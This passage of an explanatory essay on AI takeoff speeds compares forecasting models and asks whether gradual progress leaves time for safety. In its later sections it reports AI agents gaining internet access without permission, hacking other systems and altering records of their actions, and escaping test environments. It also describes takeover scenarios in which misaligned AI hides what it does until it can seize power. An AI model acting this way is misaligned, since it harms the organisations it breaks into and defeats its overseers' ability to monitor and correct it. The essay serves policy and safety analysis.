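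Christiano answered in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Once it began to favour the relevant abilities, large gains were easy to find. AI developers try to make each model as useful as they can, so they should find such gains as they go.

Davidson treats the chimpanzee comparison as evidence about the width of the gap. If training compute grows with the square of brain size, as in one of his estimates, a brain three times as large corresponds to nine times the compute. Effective compute has recently grown by more than that in a single year. On this reading, capabilities rise steeply but continuously from chimpanzee to human level, and developers would still cross that range very quickly. Davidson gave a substantial discontinuity a probability of roughly 6%.

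AI progress has sped up since 2023 without such a jump. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Models that reason at length before answering are perhaps the closest thing to a new insight since then, and they made the trend steeper. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because AI may not have reached the threshold yet, and progress could look smooth until it does.

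Davidson's model cannot test the disagreement, because it assumes the smooth curve. The closest a user can get to a jump is to set both 20%-AI and AGI at about 10³² FLOP, and the transition still takes a little over nine months.

### Why harder tasks bring an earlier wake-up

A more basic objection is that the model gives no good reason to believe any forecast, fast or slow. One critic came to this view after finding an odd result in the model.

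Suppose the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, so AGI requires 10³⁹ FLOP, while 20%-AI still requires 10³². This change gives no reason to think the easy tasks will be automated sooner, yet in the model investors wake up about 2.4 years earlier.

This happens because the rule that spaces out the thresholds uses the same unit below 20% as above it. Widening the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷ raises that unit from 3.73 to 10, which lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from 1/27 to 1/316 of the requirement for 20%. The training run that triggers wake-up shrinks from about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁹.

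The critic rewrote the rule so that the lower thresholds depend only on the one for 20%. AI that can do 5% of tasks always needs about 3.7% as much compute as AI that can do 20%, and AI that can do 10% needs about 14% as much. Under Davidson's best guesses, the new curve is nearly identical to the old one. But when the hardest tasks become harder, wake-up no longer moves, and the transition takes 11 years instead of about 8.6.

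The original rule also mishandles a late breakthrough. If a new technique took AI from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them with no further compute, Davidson's rule would delay wake-up by three years, because it would raise the compute requirements for easier tasks towards the same threshold. AGI would come a little over a year earlier than in his main scenario. With the altered code, wake-up is not delayed and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier.

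Davidson argues that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably lie close together below it as well. This is plausible if the gap reflects how much tasks differ in general, but less so if it comes from something specific to the hardest tasks, such as a need for months of practice on each problem.

### Whether a slower takeoff means earlier AGI

In Davidson's model, a wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier if the requirement for AGI stays fixed. He drew the general lesson that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, and he offered this even to people who reject the model's focus on computing.

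The objection is that whatever widens the gap may also slow the research. If the later tasks are hard to automate because they depend on human judgement, people may be hard to replace in AI research too, which would mean a more negative ρ. Firms may also find AI costly to fit into their work and so buy only models that are cheap to run. Developers could then no longer make up for a smaller training run by running the model for longer.

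The critic changed three inputs together and kept the requirement for AGI the same. The gap went from 10⁴ to 10⁷, ρ for research went from −0.5 to −1.25, and thinking time could no longer replace training. The transition became slower, and AGI arrived later. With the change in ρ alone, automating half of research can multiply output by at most about 3.5, down from 8.

Davidson's lesson therefore holds if only the gap changes. To apply it to the real world, he would also need evidence that the causes of a slow takeoff are mostly unrelated to the causes of late AGI, and he did not argue that they are.

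The same weakness affects Davidson's claim that a transition of more than ten years would require AGI to be very hard to develop. Developers might run short of good training data for the harder tasks, and disappointed investors might cut their spending. The transition could then take more than ten years even if AGI needed little compute. Davidson's model includes neither possibility, so it provides no evidence against a slow transition of this kind.

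The critic's examples show that the range from 10,000 simulations understates the uncertainty, because every simulation uses the same model structure. They don't make three years a bad guess, though.

### Coding and research judgement instead of shares of tasks

The newer AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, avoids some of these difficulties. It tracks AI's coding ability and research judgement, which people can partly measure, rather than the share of all cognitive work that AI can do.

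The first stage ends with an "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work. In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project originally estimated how much compute an automated coder requires by extrapolating METR's time horizon. It later added two other methods, extrapolating AI companies' revenue growth and the speed-up that engineers get from AI.

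In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The third stage lasts from then until superintelligence. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still needs chips to run them, so further gains in coding help less and less. Better judgement gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually happen when judgement improves so quickly that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. With Lifland's inputs at the end of 2025, doublings sped up in this way in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

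With those inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own probabilities were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

Later in 2026, the authors accounted for the time it takes to train a new model before better algorithms are of any use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves, which makes them more likely. All three authors who gave forecasts at that time assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

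Lifland's 60% can't directly check Davidson's median of three years because the two cover different periods. Lifland's begins when AI can already do all of a company's coding, which may be well after Davidson's starting point, 20%-AI. It ends with superintelligence, which Davidson expected up to a year after his own endpoint, AGI.

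## Whether gradual progress makes the transition safer

Christiano's 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, strongly influenced the view that gradual progress gives people time to respond. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

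Christiano reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so before anyone has an extremely powerful AI, someone should have a slightly weaker one that can do almost as much. The weaker AI would already be transforming the economy when the stronger one arrived, and the stronger one's developer would have only a small advantage over rivals whose AI was nearly as good.

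Christiano's claims about safety are more modest. In a slow takeoff, people would see that AI was going to transform the world well before it could kill them. Researchers could try different approaches to safety, and policymakers could learn and respond. But he expected all this to happen within a few years, and he warned that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance. He also thought some safety plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

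*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a stronger case for safety, although its two authors don't fully accept it. They were trying to reconstruct the reasoning of OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered an early start and a slow takeoff the safest combination. If abilities rise in small steps, each model goes only slightly beyond what the previous model's safety methods could handle. Researchers can also use the older model to help align the newer one (make it do what people intend). Regulators tend to act once they can see a problem, and people learn to handle AI by living with it. A month during the transition may therefore do more for safety than a month before it.

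The essay uses this to argue for moving quickly now. If developers hold back, unused computing power may pile up and allow a sudden expansion later. One objection is that developers can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. If the transition will be fast anyway, starting early only leaves less time to prepare.

A gradual transition also has a disadvantage. If several developers reach powerful AI at about the same time, some of their systems may be unsafe, and the safe ones will have to compete with them. A single developer far ahead of everyone else would not face such competition, but everyone would depend on its competence and intentions.

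### Continuity, time and warning

Davidson also expects smooth progress, but he gave about a 15% chance that the transition would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than five. The writer Scott Alexander compared such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which has no steps from one millimetre to the next but is still too steep to ski safely.

People who call progress gradual may mean that it has no jumps, that it leaves enough time to respond, or that it gives visible warning. Davidson's model assumes there are no jumps and calculates how long the transition takes. It is little help in judging whether there will be warning. Davidson notes that the model can't predict when AI will understand its own situation, deceive better than people can, or be able to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

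Smooth progress can leave little time, as a calculation separate from Davidson's model shows. It assumes that a developer releases a new model every four months and that effective compute grows at a constant rate until it has increased 10,000-fold, the size of the gap in Davidson's model. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the transition and thought hundredfold growth was possible. The middle row uses the recent rate from Crox's check of the model.

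| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap | Releases | Growth per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5.7 | 17 | 1.7-fold |
| 10.7-fold | 3.9 | 12 | 2.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 2 | 6 | 4.6-fold |

Progress doesn't jump in any of these cases. But at fivefold growth, an average release adds about five percentage points to the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, and at hundredfold growth it adds about 13. If researchers need two releases to notice a fault, understand it and correct it, they get eight attempts in the slowest case and three in the fastest.

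A lead over rivals also matters more when progress is fast. A developer four months ahead has 1.7 times as much effective compute as its rival in the slowest case and 4.6 times as much in the fastest. Christiano's argument that rivals would stay close therefore depends on both how fast and how smooth progress is.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same point about leads, and warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. His analysis centres on the generation time, which is how long one loop of AI helping to build a better AI takes. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

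Many earlier models treat improvement as a continuous flow, and in some of them AI's ability reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord treats it as a series of rounds. If Aₙ is the ability after n rounds and Tₙ is the length of round n, ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

- Aₙ grows without limit.
- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number.

If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If every round takes at least three months, at most 16 fit, and ability stays finite no matter how much each round adds.

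Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can reduce the generation time to zero, so he considers the most extreme kind of growth harder to achieve than earlier models implied. This doesn't make the transition safe, because once generations can't get any shorter, any further acceleration has to come from larger improvements in each one.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, start from published estimates of the returns to software research. They calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appears. If a training run still took three months, each new generation would then bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

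Fast progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't keep accelerating. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. He also shows that we can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on how the returns to further improvement change later.

### When abilities run ahead of effects

People notice AI mainly through its effects, which may lag behind its abilities. Davidson measured impact takeoff from when people use AI for 20% of economic tasks to when they use it for more than 95%. He guessed that this would take about ten years if AI is aligned, compared with three years for capabilities takeoff. He expected a much shorter lag in AI research, because laboratories have strong reasons to use their own models.

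Alexander imagined faster adoption in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023), a set of scenarios he wrote after talking to people involved in Davidson's study. In them, people hand over large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with nearly human abilities. In the hopeful scenario, this happens within months of the first AI as smart as the smartest people. The effects would then be easy to see, but people would already depend on AI by the time they noticed a problem.

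Davidson expected that if AI is misaligned, its impact would grow faster than its capabilities. People's decisions about where to use AI would limit its effects until the AIs realised that together they could take power, and tried to. Their capabilities could have grown smoothly for years before this sudden change.

Yudkowsky described a similar break in an online discussion of Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it if it didn't. Once it can hide everything, that reason disappears. A small gain in ability could therefore change the AI's behaviour completely, and its earlier good behaviour would have been falsely reassuring.

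He also doubted that weaker AI would transform the economy first. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if most of the delay comes from bureaucracy. If many industries have similar obstacles, world output could stay close to its usual trend until AI can get around them. Christiano's four-year doubling would then never happen, so it couldn't provide the expected warning.

Davidson thought this kind of surprise possible but unlikely. He gave a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, the level at which investors in his model start rapidly increasing their spending on AI. He expected AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it became that dangerous. Developers would also be trying hard to earn money from AI and to keep it from taking power.

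Even on these assumptions, the useful warning period is shorter than the transition. On Davidson's threshold curve, AI that can perform 60% of tasks has crossed a little over half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. In the example above, reaching that point takes 3.1 years and about nine releases at fivefold growth, or 1.1 years and about three releases at hundredfold growth. If the danger begins at 85%, people have 4.7 years of warning at fivefold growth and 1.7 years at hundredfold growth.

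Outsiders may have less time than that. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their most capable research systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research before outsiders knew. But less capable systems can cause visible trouble before AI reaches 20%, which would give people an earlier warning.

### What happened in 2026

The leading laboratories quickly automated parts of their own research in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

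Change was much slower in the rest of the economy. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, and use at work is rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Davidson's distinction between capabilities and impact would lead one to expect this difference, but the difference doesn't confirm his forecast. None of these figures measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. The laboratories' figures cover only AI research, and OpenAI's figures include only tasks that its researchers chose to give to agents. The business figures measure use and profit, which could stay low for years after AI became able to do more. Crox's rerun of the model puts 20%-AI in 2026, but this evidence doesn't show whether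 that is right.

The behavior of agents also provided clear warnings that year. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 internal agents that were meant to work separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

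Whether such warnings help depends on how people respond, and Yudkowsky used Covid to argue against expecting too much of that response. The danger was obvious, but rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed, and regulators kept to their usual pace.

Companies and governments responded to the problems with AI agents, at least to some extent. METR reported in October that when outside researchers began testing OpenAI's safeguards, the company had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

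These steps may catch more misbehaviour, but they do not limit how quickly companies develop more capable models. Warnings can also reach governments late. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. With a new model every four months, a delay that long takes up most of the time between releases.

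### What people could do with a few years

Even a few years could be valuable if researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are too weak to cause a catastrophe. They could also use these systems to help with alignment research. Supporters of this approach argue that checking such research is much easier than doing it, and that an AI needs only narrow abilities to help. A safe assistant could then help researchers make a slightly more capable one, and so on.

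This plan needs smooth progress, because each assistant has to be good enough to help with the next. It also needs assistants that people can trust. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system that helps train the next one may deliberately pass on its faults.

Small steps can also make people less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* compares a fast takeoff to switching on a particle collider, where people may stop to examine the risk because there is one obvious moment of danger. When AI abilities grow slowly, researchers may take each step without reassessing the danger, because the last step did no harm.

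More assistants also can't shorten every kind of work. Even a slow transition is too short if safety research takes a year longer. AI may also speed up some threats more than the defences against them. In cybersecurity, attack and defence can both move at the speed of software. But if AI helped design both a biological virus and a vaccine, the virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

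Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before they know whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and what goes wrong. Governments could also require outside evaluators to test systems before companies use them internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. Ord would add generation times to the reports, especially for the main training run and for later training by trial and error.

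Other proposals would slow the transition itself. Governments could limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, or require a pause when models reach certain levels. In the example above, keeping growth to fivefold a year instead of a hundredfold would give researchers 17 releases to learn from instead of six. Rival countries would need ways to check each other's compliance with such limits, and Chan and colleagues want governments to develop these in advance. They also suggest procedures for stopping particular research programs in data centres, and emergency plans for a loss of control or sudden disruption of the labour market.

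Slowing AI down would delay its benefits, including new medical treatments. A government could also abuse the power to slow AI down by restricting every company except the one it favoured.
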